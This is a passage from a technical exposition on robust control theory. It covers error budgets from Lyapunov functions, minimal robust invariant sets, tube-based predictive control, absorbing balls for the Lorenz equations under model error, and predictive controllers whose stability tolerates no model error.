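Suppose the error has a constant bound, |d| ≤ ε. Then V₁ decreases wherever |x| > 3.618ε, and the final region it guarantees is its smallest sublevel set containing the disc of that radius. This region is an ellipse that extends to |x| = 5.85ε. If the weight has to stay within |x| ≤ 1, the tolerated error is ε = 0.17.

A fixed error d moves the rest point to −A⁻¹d, which is never more than 1.62ε from the old one. The proved region is more than three times as wide as that. Part of the excess comes from the choice of V₁, since V₂ gives a proved radius of 3.46ε for the same system. Another part reflects how the system actually behaves, because an error that keeps changing direction as the weight swings can drive it farther than a fixed one. Adding up the worst possible pushes numerically gives a radius of 2.74ε, so no proof that covers all errors of size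 ε could give a smaller one. The remaining gap between 2.74ε and 3.46ε comes from using ellipses to enclose a region that is not an ellipse.

| Error bound | Budget from V₁ | Budget from V₂ | Limit for changing errors | Limit for fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, k | 0.276 | 0.433 | 0.433 (with memory) | 0.5 |
| Constant ε, with \|x\| ≤ 1 | 0.171 | 0.289 | 0.365 | 0.618 (final position only) |

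If the real error comes from a tilted table or a miscalibrated sensor, the last column applies, and V₁ is too conservative by a factor of 3.6. Most of the conservatism that remains with V₂ comes from treating a fixed error as one that could change at any moment.

### The minimal robust invariant set

The region extending to 2.74ε is the minimal robust invariant set, which every other closed robust invariant set contains. If it fits inside the limits, a guarantee exists; otherwise, some admissible error drives the state past them.

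In discrete time the scalar case takes one line. Let

x⁺ = ax + w, with 0 < a < 1 and |w| ≤ ε,

where x⁺ is the next state and w is the error made in one step. A constant push of ε drives the state toward ε/(1 − a), and nothing can drive it farther from rest, so the minimal set is |x| ≤ ε/(1 − a). With the limit |x| ≤ 1, the budget is 1 − a. That is 0.1 for a = 0.9 and only 0.01 for a = 0.99.

Whether the second system is really ten times as fragile depends on the length of a step. If a is closer to 1 only because the controller runs ten times as often, error has a tenth of the time to accumulate in each step, and the system is no more fragile. If the steps are equally long, the pull toward rest is about ten times weaker.

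Schulze Darup, Schaich and Cannon (2016) turn this into a general error budget for linear systems in *How scaling of the disturbance set affects robust positively invariant sets*. They multiply the assumed disturbance set by a factor α and find the largest α, called the critical disturbance factor, for which a robust invariant set still fits inside the limits. They prove that this factor exists when the undisturbed system is stable and the limits are bounded. They compute it to within 0.01% by solving linear programs, a standard kind of optimization problem that can be solved quickly.

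The guarantee disappears abruptly above the critical factor. In the simplest example, a = 0.5, the limit is |x| ≤ 2 and the assumed disturbance bound is |w| ≤ 1, which makes the critical factor exactly 1. Every state within the limits is safe up to that factor. If the disturbance bound is 1% larger, some sequence of disturbances breaks the limit within seven steps from any start. In general, the largest robust invariant set gives little warning of this loss, because it still touches the limits just before it vanishes.

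That set may therefore be large even when a slightly larger disturbance would eliminate it. Schulze Darup and colleagues computed the critical factor for eleven examples, most of them from the literature. One had a factor of about 1.0076, so a disturbance less than 1% larger than assumed would leave no invariant set. They remark that such sets may be useless in practice. Another example had a factor of 3.36, and a third had a factor of 0.3, so the assumed disturbance was already more than three times too large.

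These results assume that the matrix A is known and only w is uncertain. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, also let the matrix vary within a family, so their problem includes both proportional and constant errors. If the family is uniformly stable, they give a necessary and sufficient condition for a robust invariant set to exist within the limits, based on the states the system can reach in the long run under disturbances.

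### Adding up sets

With several state variables the disturbance w lies in a set W, and the minimal robust invariant set is an infinite sum of sets. Starting from rest, the state after many steps is the latest disturbance, plus A times the one before, plus A² times the one before that, and so on. Each can be any element of W, so the reachable states fill

W ⊕ AW ⊕ A²W ⊕ …,

where ⊕ denotes the Minkowski sum, the set of all totals formed by taking one element from each set. In the scalar case this is the series ε + aε + a²ε + …, which adds up to ε/(1 − a). In higher dimensions there is usually no closed formula, and every further term can add new corners to the shape.

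Stopping after s terms gives a set Fₛ that is slightly too small and generally not invariant. *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set* (Raković, Kerrigan and colleagues, 2005) gives a simple correction. Because A is stable, for large enough s the set AˢW fits inside ζW, a copy of W scaled by some ζ < 1. The enlarged set Fₛ/(1 − ζ) is then robustly invariant.

A state in the enlarged set stays there after one step of the system. Multiplying by A moves every term in the sum one place along, and the last becomes AˢW/(1 − ζ), which fits inside ζW/(1 − ζ). Adding the new disturbance W gives a set contained in W/(1 − ζ), the first term of the enlarged sum.

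To decide how many terms to compute, the engineer picks a tolerance and increases s until ζ/(1 − ζ) times Fₛ fits inside a ball of that radius. The enlarged set then exceeds the true minimal set by no more than the tolerance. For ζ = 0.01, the enlarged set is at most about 1% too wide in any direction. Reaching this ζ takes 44 terms if each step scales W by 0.9, and 459 if each step scales it by 0.99. The theorem also requires W to contain a small ball around zero, so that disturbances can act in every direction.

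### Tube-based predictive control

In predictive control, a computer uses the model to plan the next several control moves, applies the first one and then plans again from the new state. *Nonlinear model predictive control* (Rawlings, 2022) examines the robustness that replanning may provide on its own. Tube-based predictive control is instead designed to tolerate error up to a known size.

The controller keeps a planned state z, which follows the model without error, and lets the true state x deviate from it. Besides the planned move it applies a correction that depends on x − z. For a linear system and a linear correction with gain K, the deviation e = x − z obeys

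e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w,

where B describes how the control acts on the state. This is the kind of equation that the previous calculations cover. If the deviation starts in a robust invariant set R, it stays there, and the true state stays inside a tube with cross-section R around the plan. The planner then only has to keep every z far enough from the limits for the whole of R to fit around it. It also has to leave enough control unused for the correction.

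In an example from *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005), a cart's position must stay below 1.85 and its velocity below 2. The control can have a magnitude of at most 2.4, and each step adds an unknown disturbance of up to 0.5 to both position and velocity. The published correction law gives a tube that extends 0.925 in position and 1 in velocity. The planner can therefore use only half of the position and velocity limits, and the correction reserves 0.88 of the available control. In return, if a first plan exists from the starting state, the state converges exponentially to R without breaking any limit. The method needs only slightly more computation than ordinary predictive control.

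The tube grows in proportion to the disturbance. If the disturbance were twice the assumed size, this tube would take up both limits, and the planned velocity could never be positive. With any larger disturbance, the planned velocity would always have to be negative, so no plan could bring the cart to rest. When limits apply on both sides, a large enough disturbance makes the tightened set empty, so the optimization problem has no solution and the method supplies no control move.

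The size of R depends on the correction law, so an empty R does not mean that the system is about to fail. In *Optimized Robust Control Invariant Sets for Constrained Linear Discrete-Time Systems*, Raković, Mayne and colleagues (2005) consider the same cart with slightly different limits and disturbances of up to 1. With two standard linear feedback laws, the computed invariant sets break the position and velocity limits, and the feedback would need control of up to 2.47 and 3, but only 2.4 is available. They then used a linear program to compute a more flexible, piecewise linear law. The resulting invariant sets satisfy every limit and need control of at most 1.975. The earlier failures were therefore due to the feedback, since the cart and the disturbances were the same.

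The remaining margin also depends on the system's state. *Anytime Primal–Dual Certification of the Maximum Disturbance Radius in Robust MPC* (2026) computes it at each state by using a linear program to find the largest scaling of the disturbance set for which the tube controller still has an admissible plan. The margin can be much smaller close to a limit than near rest, so a single figure for the whole system may be misleading.

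### Model error inside the tube

To use a tube against model error, an engineer needs a set W that contains the error at every state and control input that may occur. For a model identified from data, *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) uses a ball as W. The ball's radius grows with the largest control input the design allows, because the model's error grows with the input.

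Using a single W for the whole operating range ignores the fact that a proportional error shrinks with the state. For k = 0.4, V₂ can be used to prove that the oscillator comes to rest. Within |x| ≤ 1 the error never exceeds 0.4, so it also satisfies a constant bound of ε = 0.4, but the true limit for a constant bound is 0.365. A method that uses only the constant bound therefore has to reject a system that is provably stable. *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) describes a similar problem with controllers designed from data, where the tubes become large if the error bound has to hold over all admissible states and controls, especially when the operating region is wide. Its method uses data on the system under feedback to refine the bound and to choose a gain that narrows the tube.

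### Making the tube smaller

The cart's tube has the same cross-section throughout the plan. *Efficient Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC via Variables Restriction and Template Selection* (2025) lists more flexible families. A homothetic tube can grow or shrink along the plan while keeping its shape, and an elastic tube can also change its proportions. In a configuration-constrained tube, the faces keep their orientations, but the planner can move them separately as long as the overall structure stays the same. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) points out that the rigid tube is the special case in which every scaling factor equals 1, so the extra freedom can only enlarge the set of problems with a solution. The planner needs more computing time, however, because it has more variables to choose at every step. *Zonotope-Based Elastic Tube Model Predictive Control* (Diaconescu, Stoican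 and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off and reduces the computing time by building the tube from zonotopes, which are sums of line segments.

*Explicit Bounds on the Hausdorff Distance for Truncated mRPI Sets* (2025) computes the fixed tube more accurately. It adds up finitely many terms of the set sum and encloses the remainder in a small ball with a proved radius. Its test system has two state variables with limits of ±2, a control limit of ±1 and disturbances of up to 0.05 in each component. For a requested accuracy of 0.01, the method needs 37 terms and leaves a remainder of about 0.0092. The paper reports a much smaller tube than the one it compares against, and a substantially larger region in which the planner can work.

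The remaining conservatism can be computed from the matrices in the paper. The exact minimal set extends 0.114 in the first component and 0.426 in the second, and the certified tube 0.122 and 0.433. Subtracting the tube from the original limits of ±2 leaves the planner about ±1.88 and ±1.57. With this feedback law, the disturbance could grow to 4.7 times its assumed size before the exact set reached a limit, and to 4.6 times before the certified tube did.

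For that system, a better enclosure could gain only about 2%. Any large improvement would have to come from a different feedback law or a smaller W. Dey and Bhasin (2026) pursue both in *Adaptive Tube MPC*. Their controller starts with a range of possible values for the model's parameters and narrows that range using measurements taken while it runs. As the range narrows, the controller updates its feedback gain and the tube shrinks, so the planner can use some of the room it had to reserve at the start.

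## The Lorenz equations: a bound that survives chaos and model error

Unlike the oscillator, which comes to rest when left alone, a chaotic system never settles, and two copies of it that start almost identically soon behave quite differently. We can still use a Lyapunov function to prove that such a system stays within a fixed distance of some point. Some kinds of model error, however large, only increase that distance, but another kind can remove the bound even when the error is tiny.

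The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the standard example in 1963 as a simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

The state variable x describes how fast the fluid circulates, and y and z describe temperature differences. Lorenz chose σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, which make all three rest points unstable. The state circles one of them an irregular number of times, crosses over to circle another, and never repeats itself. The set it traces out in the long run is called the attractor.

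### How quickly forecasts fail

The distance between two neighbouring trajectories grows on average like e^(λt), where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, about 0.9 for Lorenz's values. This exponent is a different concept from a Lyapunov function. In *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity*, Tang, Sapsis and Azizan (2024) estimate that an initial error reaches a given tolerance after roughly ln(tolerance/error)/λ. An error of one millionth therefore grows to 10, about a quarter of the attractor's width, in 18 time units. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by less than 8 time units.

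Model error has the same effect. Even if the starting state is known exactly, a constant error of one millionth in the equations ruins the forecast after about 18 time units. No realistic model can predict the path for long, so a certificate has to guarantee something other than the path.

According to a lecture handout from Harvard University, the Lorenz equations shrink every volume of states at the rate σ + 1 + β, about 13.7, so a cloud of starting states keeps only about a millionth of its volume after one time unit. This doesn't prove that the states stay bounded, because a cloud can get thinner while stretching without limit.

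### Where the quadratic terms cancel

Let r be the distance from the point (0, 0, 38), let w = z − 38, and take V = r²/2 = (x² + y² + w²)/2. To find dV/dt, multiply each equation by x, y and w respectively:

x · dx/dt = −10x² + 10xy

y · dy/dt = 28xy − xyz − y²

w · dz/dt = xyz − 38xy − (8/3)zw

The two xyz terms cancel when the lines are added. So do the xy terms, since 10 + 28 − 38 = 0, which is the reason for centring V at 38. What remains is

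dV/dt = −10x² − y² − (8/3)w² − (304/3)w.

Setting aside −r² leaves −9x² − (5/3)w² − (304/3)w, which is never more than C ≈ 1540. Hence

dV/dt ≤ −r² + C.

Far from the centre, the quadratic terms −xz and xy are the largest in the equations, but they act at right angles to the line from the centre. They turn the state around the centre without moving it outward, and the smaller linear terms move it inward.

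V decreases wherever the distance r from the centre exceeds √C, about 39.2. The ball of that radius is absorbing, meaning that a state inside can't leave and trajectories from every starting point converge to the ball. A state that starts 1,000 from the centre is within 40 of it after five time units. The ball is nearly as small as possible, because it must contain the origin, a rest point 38 from the centre. Inside the ball V keeps rising and falling, so the proof gives no information about the state's path there.

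In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Compute Trapping Regions for Lossless Quadratic Systems* (2024), Liao, Heide and colleagues trace this type of energy argument to Lorenz's 1963 paper, which made the system famous for being unpredictable and also showed how to bound it.

### Three kinds of model error

With a model error d, the central inequality becomes

dV/dt ≤ −r² + C + r|d|.

Suppose first that |d| ≤ ε everywhere. The right-hand side is negative beyond the radius

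(ε + √(ε² + 4C))/2,

so the ball of this radius is absorbing. The radius is 39.2 for ε = 0 and 44.6 for ε = 10. It is finite for every ε and never more than 39.2 + ε. The bound for ε = 10 is not very conservative either, since a steady push of 10 in the −z direction creates a rest point 41.75 from the centre.

If the error can grow with distance, so that |d| ≤ kr, the inequality becomes dV/dt ≤ −(1 − k)r² + C, and the absorbing radius is √(C/(1 − k)) for any k below 1. The system may stay bounded for somewhat larger k, but at k = 8/3 an error that acts only on z can cancel the damping in z and send every state on the vertical axis through the centre to infinity. The true limit on k for a bound that holds from every starting point is therefore between 1 and 8/3.

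The third kind of error grows as the square of the distance, |d| ≤ δr². The possible increase in V is then δr³, which exceeds the decrease r² at large distances however small δ is. The linear terms pull inward at a rate of at most about 10r, so an outward error of δr² exceeds them beyond a distance of roughly 10/δ. From there the state can actually reach infinity in finite time.

Closer in, a ball of radius r is still invariant if r² − δr³ ≥ C. The left side peaks at r = 2/(3δ), where it equals 4/(27δ²), so some ball satisfies the condition only if

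δ ≤ 2/√(27C) ≈ 0.0098.

Above this value, no ball around the centre is invariant under every such error. A set of another shape might be invariant. But once δ exceeds 0.0175, a downward error can drive even a state that starts at the centre to infinity.

The three bounds can be compared by giving them the same size, say 10, at the edge of the original ball.

| Bound on the error | Condition | Final distance if the error is 10 at r = 39.2 | Starts covered |
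|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, ε | any ε | 44.6 | all |
| Proportional, kr | k < 1 | 45.5 | all |
| Quadratic, δr² | δ < 0.0098 | 47.1 | within 142 of the centre |

The final distances are nearly equal, so measurements on the attractor would hardly distinguish the three cases, but the guarantees differ for states that start far away. If the errors are ten times larger, the bound for the constant error is still a ball of radius 114, while there is no guarantee for the other two.

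Whether a bound holds from every start depends more on the kind of error than on its size. A constant error of 1,000 enlarges the ball to a radius of about 1,002, but a quadratic error with δ equal to one millionth can destroy the global bound, even though it is only 0.0015 at the edge of the original ball. That quadratic error is harmless for any start within nearly a million units of the centre, so size matters again if the system never starts far out.

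The direction of the error matters too. Suppose the true ρ is 33 and the model uses 28. The error in the second equation is then 5x, which can be as large as 5r, well over the limit for proportional errors. But it adds only 5xy to dV/dt, and the terms in x and y, −10x² + 5xy − y², are still negative definite. The same V proves boundedness for changes in ρ of up to 6.3 in either direction, and moving its centre to (0, 0, ρ + σ) proves it for every positive ρ.

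### Quadratic models fitted to data

An engineer who doesn't know the equations can fit them to measurements. A popular method, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), fits each rate of change as a sum of a few terms from a list such as x, xy and z². A quadratic model with three variables has 30 coefficients, and its quadratic terms preserve the energy r²/2 only if ten sums of those coefficients are exactly zero. A fit to noisy data will generally leave all ten sums slightly nonzero, so the fitted model differs from the true system by a quadratic error.

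According to *Stochastic Physics-Constrained Operator Inference for Complex Systems* (2026), the outward part of a quadratic term adds energy in proportion to the cube of the distance from the origin, while linear damping removes it only in proportion to the square, so the model can blow up in finite time. The outward part also changes sign when the state is reflected through the origin, so whenever the cancellation fails, the quadratic terms push outward in at least one direction.

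Some small errors are harmless. If the fit gives 1.01xy instead of xy in the third equation, weighting y and z slightly differently in V restores the cancellation. *Trapping Regions for Quadratic Systems with Generalized Lossless Nonlinearities* (2026) searches for such reweighted energies, whose sublevel sets are ellipsoids instead of balls. But no quadratic V can cancel a spurious 0.01y² in the second equation. If y starts at one million, this term drives it to infinity in about 0.0001 time units.

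With enough noise in the data, a fitted model can fail even from ordinary starting states. Kaptanoglu, Callaham and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting global stability in data-driven models of quadratic nonlinear dynamics*, fitted Lorenz models to single, very noisy trajectories and tested them from random states with every coordinate between −10 and 10. Most of the models fitted without constraints diverged. Enforcing the cancellation made most of them stable, but many then settled at a rest point, unlike the true system. "Trapping SINDy" enforces the cancellation and also steers the fit toward models with an absorbing ball. It gave the best results, and its models stayed on the correct attractor.

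The extra step is needed because cancellation alone doesn't bound a system. In *On long-term boundedness of Galerkin models*, Schlegel and Noack (2013) prove a necessary and sufficient condition for a quadratic system with this cancellation to have an absorbing ball outside which the distance from the centre always decreases. Some choice of centre must make the linear terms damp motion in every direction. For the Lorenz equations, (0, 0, 38) is such a centre.

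Schlegel and Noack's main application is the flow behind a cylinder, where vortices break away alternately from the two sides. An eight-variable model, with the cancellation enforced, reproduces the regular shedding accurately but diverges from some initial conditions far from it. They searched a large region for a suitable centre and found none. When they added a ninth variable, which describes how the average flow differs from the steady flow, they could find a centre, which proved the new model bounded. The eight-variable model had lacked damping, but this was not apparent from its accurate fit near the attractor.

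Their search uses simulated annealing, which can miss a centre that exists, so a failed search isn't conclusive. Liao and colleagues replace the search with a convex optimization problem that determines whether a centre exists, for systems with up to about a hundred variables. They also compute the smallest absorbing ball around a given centre.

That second calculation matters because the usual formula for the radius is conservative. It divides the constant push at the centre by the weakest damping in any direction, and for the Lorenz equations it gives 101 instead of 39.2. The push acts along z, where the damping is 8/3, but the formula uses the damping of 1 along y. Kaptanoglu and colleagues report a ball of radius 106 for a Lorenz model fitted to clean data, even though its coefficients are within 0.3% of the true ones. For another system, an atmospheric oscillator, their ball is almost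 600 times as wide as the region the data occupy, so it proves little more than that the state can't go to infinity.

The formula has also led to a published error. Schlegel and Noack give a radius of 32 for the Lorenz system, which can't be right because the ball would exclude the rest point at the origin. Kaptanoglu and colleagues traced the error to a likely typo in an earlier equation. Checking that the claimed ball contains every known rest point would have revealed the wrong radius.

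### Building the bound into the model

Trapping SINDy encourages the fitted model to have an absorbing ball but does not guarantee one, and Kaptanoglu and colleagues could not obtain one for a nine-variable wake model. They found no unbounded trajectory from many random starting points, but had no proof of boundedness. Later methods restrict the search to models that are bounded by construction. *Guaranteed Stable Quadratic Models and their applications in SINDy and Operator Inference* (2023) writes the coefficients in a form that satisfies both the cancellation and the damping condition for any fitted parameter values.

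Alcalde and Fantuzzi (2026), in *Data-driven discovery of polynomial ODEs with provably bounded solutions*, extend the idea to polynomials of any degree. Their method, SILAS, fits the rule of motion f and a polynomial V together, subject to

b − V − α∇V·f ≥ 0

at every state, for a positive constant α. Outside the set where V ≤ b, this forces V to decrease. Checking directly that a polynomial is never negative is intractable in general, so SILAS requires the left-hand side to be a sum of squares, which standard solvers can enforce. Alcalde and Fantuzzi tried the method on 109 chaotic systems and report that it works robustly when there is enough data, including on systems that are not polynomial.

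They also show that the highest-degree terms must cancel whenever the degree of f is even. In an odd-degree model, these terms can instead pull trajectories inward. With cubic damping in every direction, for example, V decreases at a rate proportional to r⁴ at large distances. A quadratic error adds at most δr³ to the derivative of V, so it cannot destroy the global bound.

For neural networks, Tang and colleagues add a final layer that corrects the network's output. They train a quadratic V and a level c along with the network, and require dV/dt ≤ c − V at every state. If the network's proposed rate of change f̂ satisfies this, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the layer subtracts just enough of it in the direction of ∇V:

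f* = f̂ − ∇V · max(0, ∇V·f̂ + V − c)/|∇V|².

Every trajectory of the corrected model converges to the set where V ≤ c. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. For the true Lorenz equations with V = r²/2, it would give a radius of 48.7 instead of 39.2.

Tang and colleagues trained a Lorenz model on ten short trajectories and ran it for 50,000 steps, or 500 time units. It stayed bounded and traced out the attractor well. They also compared corrected and uncorrected networks on two larger chaotic systems, with five and eight variables. The uncorrected network blew up on both, while the corrected one stayed bounded and reproduced the true system's energy spectrum.

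*ECO* (Goertzen, Tang and Azizan, 2025) applies a similar correction to models that predict a whole field one time step ahead. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts, the uncorrected model blew up during a run of 2,000 steps, while the corrected one stayed bounded. The correction reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution of values and the true one from 0.63 to 0.02. On a turbulent flow over 10,000 steps, it reduced the divergence from 0.14 to 0.06. Since the uncorrected models left the attractor, these figures mostly measure the benefit of staying bounded, and comparison with a stable model would have been a harder test.

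### Does the bound hold for the true system?

A bound built into a model holds whatever the training data were. In the fading-pull equation from the scalar examples, under a constant error of 0.1, states that start within 9 units of rest return, but one that starts at 10 escapes. A network with the correction layer, trained only on the trajectories that return, would be provably bounded from every start, including those from which the true system escapes.

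To carry the bound over, one needs a bound on the learned model's error d. The true system then satisfies

dV/dt ≤ c − V + |∇V||d|,

and since V is quadratic, the same three cases arise as before. For the Lorenz equations the outcome is unfavourable. The output of a standard neural network grows at most in proportion to the distance from the origin, while the true rates of change grow as its square. The difference is therefore a quadratic error, which this inequality cannot tolerate globally.

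The true Lorenz system is bounded anyway, but the learned V is unlikely to prove this for every starting state. The terms −xz and xy cancel only if V gives y and z exactly equal weights and contains no products of different variables. Training will almost never produce such a V, and any other quadratic V increases along the true system at some states far from the origin. The learned ellipsoid may still contain the attractor and may even be invariant, but showing this requires knowing the true dynamics on its boundary.

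Goertzen and colleagues evaluated the learned V along simulated trajectories of the true Lorenz system, and it stayed below the level c. This is good evidence that the ellipsoid contains the part of the attractor that those trajectories visited, but the simulations don't show what happens to a state that a disturbance has pushed elsewhere. Alcalde and Fantuzzi likewise expect the estimates SILAS makes from data to be accurate on bounded regions with plenty of samples, whereas the inequality it enforces on the fitted model covers the whole space.

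A system's physics can fill part of this gap. *Data-driven nonlinear aerodynamics models with certifiably optimal boundedness properties* (2025) derives the cancellation from the equations of incompressible flow, in which the quadratic term only moves energy between patterns of motion. If both the true system and the model have this property, their difference has it too, so the quadratic part of the error drops out of dV/dt and only the constant and linear parts need to be bounded.

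Another approach is to keep the known physics in the model and let the network learn only a bounded correction. *Identifiability Guarantees for Drivers and Dynamics of Delayed Physical Systems* (2026) proves that, under suitable conditions, good long-run behaviour carries over between a true and a learned system with delays and random noise if their dynamics differ by a bounded amount. This bounded difference corresponds to the constant error bound, the least strict of the three.

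Even when a bound carries over to a learned model, the model can behave wrongly within it. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) tests learned Lorenz models by taking 2,000 states from the lower part of the attractor, pushing each one down by a set distance and running the model for 60 time units. Some runs settle into behaviour that the true system doesn't have, either becoming nearly motionless or staying away from the training data. Models trained to match the true slopes at states slightly off the attractor withstand larger pushes.

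An accurate forecast does little to rule this out, since chaos also spoils forecasts from good models. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* argues that a controller needs a bound on the error in the rule of motion itself. The data-driven studies of chaotic systems it reviews achieve good predictions, realistic statistics or successful control in simulation, but none reports such a bound.

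## Controllers that tolerate no model error at all

Every system so far that comes to rest on its own tolerates some model error, at least from starting states near rest. Other systems settle from every start and tolerate none. The control theorist Andrew Teel has used this one, which moves in discrete time and has two state variables:

x⁺ = (0, |x|) if x₁ ≠ 0

x⁺ = (0, 0) if x₁ = 0

From (3, 4) the state goes to (0, 5) and then to rest. Every start reaches rest in at most two steps.

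Suppose that the true system adds a small δ to the first coordinate at each step. That coordinate is then never zero, so the second rule never applies. The state moves from x to (δ, |x|), and after k steps its distance from rest is √(|x(0)|² + kδ²). This distance increases at every step and without limit, even if the state starts at rest. For δ = 0.001 the growth is slow, and a state that starts at distance 5 takes 75 million steps to reach distance 10.

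Ordinary random noise has the same effect as a constant or adversarial error, because it is almost never exactly zero. A simulation of the model would not reveal this failure, because the computer sets the first coordinate to exactly zero and the state comes to rest on the next step.

### A Lyapunov function that has to jump

Adding up the distances from rest along a trajectory gives a Lyapunov function for this system:

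V(x) = 2|x| if x₁ ≠ 0, and V(x) = |x| if x₁ = 0.

V falls by |x| at every step, which at least halves it, so the shrink factor ρ in the discrete-time error budget (1 − ρ)c/L has a favorable value of ½. But V doubles as soon as the state leaves the vertical axis, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L and the formula gives no error budget.

A different V would not help. Suppose that some continuous V fell by at least α(|x|) at every step, with α of class K. Take a state just off the axis at distance 5 from the origin. The system moves it to (0, 5), so V(0, 5) must be lower than V at the starting state by at least α(5). Then choose starting states ever closer to (0, 5), all at distance 5. By continuity, their values of V approach V(0, 5), so V(0, 5) would have to be lower than itself by at least α(5), which is impossible.

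The minimum decrease α(|x|) is essential to this argument. The function |x| + x₁² is continuous and falls at every step, but off the axis it falls only by x₁². Close to the axis, x₁² is nearly zero even when the state is far from the origin, so a tiny error cancels the decrease. A program that checked only whether V falls at each state would accept this function.

### When stability is robust

*On the Robustness of KL-Stability for Difference Inclusions* (Kellett and Teel, 2006) proves that robust stability is equivalent to the existence of a smooth Lyapunov function, and that the existence of a continuous one implies robust stability. For a system x⁺ = f(x) with its rest point at zero, f may be discontinuous but must be locally bounded, meaning that its values stay within a finite range near each state. The Lyapunov function V must be defined for all states, lie between two class K∞ functions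 of |x|, and fall at each step by at least a continuous function of the state that is positive everywhere except at zero.

Robust stability means that there is one function β of class KL that works for every tolerance η > 0 and every bounded set of starting states, in the following sense. For some δ > 0, all errors of at most δ in the motion and in the measured state leave

|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + η.

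The allowed δ may shrink as the set of starting states grows, as it does for the fading-pull equation. The theorem guarantees that δ is positive but does not give its value.

*On robustness of stability and Lyapunov functions for discontinuous difference equations* (2002), an earlier paper by the same pair, proposes a regularization of discontinuous systems that gives a test for robustness without a Lyapunov function. From each state, the regularized system can move to any limit of f along states that approach it. The original system's stability is robust exactly when the regularized system is asymptotically stable, counting all its possible trajectories. In Teel's example, the regularized system can go from (0, 5) to rest, but it can also stay at (0, 5) forever, so the original stability is not robust.

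If f is continuous, its only limit at x is f(x), so the enlarged system is the same as the original. Asymptotic stability then always implies some robustness. An asymptotically stable system can have no robustness only if f is discontinuous, and a controller that chooses between plans can easily make f discontinuous.

### How predictive control works

A predictive controller runs sequences of N control moves on the model, where N is the horizon, and for each sequence adds up a stage cost ℓ(x, u), such as x² + u², over the predicted steps. It applies the first move of the sequence with the lowest total and then replans, as the tube-based controllers did. Pannocchia et al. (2011) note that most industrial applications use a design that ignores disturbances.

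A short plan can score well only because it postpones problems until after the horizon. To prevent this, designers often add a terminal constraint, which requires the predicted state to end in a given set. The simplest such set is the rest point alone.

For example, let x⁺ = x + u with stage cost x² + u², and suppose the controller plans two moves that must end at the origin. The optimal plan covers two thirds of the distance with the first move and one third with the second, at a total cost of 5x²/3. The controller applies the first move and then plans again from x/3, so its next move covers two thirds of the remaining distance. Each step therefore reduces the optimal cost to a ninth of its previous value.

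The optimal cost decreases in general because the old plan is still available. After the first move, the remaining moves still lead to rest, and adding a move that stays there gives a full plan from the new state. This shifted plan costs what the old one did, minus the stage cost already paid. The new optimum can't be more expensive than the shifted plan, so

V⁰(x⁺) ≤ V⁰(x) − ℓ(x, u),

where V⁰ is the optimal cost and u is the move applied. If ℓ grows with the distance from rest and V⁰ is small near rest, V⁰ is a Lyapunov function for the model. With a larger terminal set, the designer also needs a terminal cost and a local controller that lowers it by at least the stage cost at every step. Rawlings recalls that understanding this requirement was a big research challenge for nonlinear predictive control.

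The argument nowhere uses continuity of V⁰. It therefore proves stability on the model and leaves open whether the controller tolerates any error.

### How a constraint makes the cost jump

Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003), in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*, showed that state constraints, or terminal constraints combined with short horizons, can leave a predictive controller with no robustness. They published the work in full as *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (2004). A system of the terminal-constraint kind is

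x⁺ = (x₁(1 − u), |x|u), with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

This rule is continuous in both the state and the control. Let the stage cost be |x|, and require the plan to end at rest after two moves. If x₁ is not zero, the only plan that works is u = 1, which takes the state to (0, |x|), followed by u = 0. If x₁ is zero, the controller can reach rest in one step by choosing u = 0.

The controlled system is therefore Teel's example, and the optimal cost is the V found there. At (0, 5) the cost is 5, but at (0.001, 5) it is about 10. From (0.001, 5), a first move of u = 0 would take the state to (0.001, 0), very close to the origin. The terminal constraint rules this out because one more move can't bring the state from there to the origin.

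Allowing three moves cures the problem. From (0.001, 5) the controller can now use a first move close to zero and spend the other two on the remainder, at a total cost of about 5.002. The optimal cost becomes

V⁰(x) = |x| + min{ |x|, 2|x₁||x| / √(x₁² + |x|²) },

which is continuous everywhere, so by Kellett and Teel's theorem the controller is robust. The control itself still jumps, from ¼ to 1, where |x₁| = |x|/√3. With a constant error of 0.001 in the first coordinate, the three-move controller brings the state from (0.001, 5) to within 0.0023 of rest and keeps it there. The two-move controller lets it drift away for ever.

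State constraints can cause a similar jump. Suppose a robot's optimal route passes just beside a forbidden region. A small displacement can block that route and leave only a long detour, so the cost jumps. DeHaan and Guay (2006), in *Nonconvex Optimization and Robustness in Realtime Model Predictive Control*, describe a remedy that tightens the state constraints progressively along the plan. Later parts of the plan then keep slightly more distance from the forbidden region, so a small error doesn't make the remaining moves inadmissible. Teel, in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, recasts some state-constrained problems to guarantee robust stability.

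DeHaan and Guay also consider errors in the measured state. If a controller replans very quickly and two routes give about the same value of the objective it minimizes, a small measurement error can make it alternate between them and follow neither. Their controller improves several plans in parallel and switches to another only when that plan's objective value is lower by a set percentage. In a simulated chemical reactor with a forbidden range of pressures and temperatures, the controller starts with a plan that passes on one side of the range and switches to the other side in time to avoid it.

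### A jump that does no harm

Kellett and Teel's theorem depends on whether any continuous Lyapunov function exists. A discontinuous optimal cost cannot be that function, but the system may have another that is continuous. In *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) prove robustness for a large class of predictive controllers without assuming that the optimal cost is continuous.

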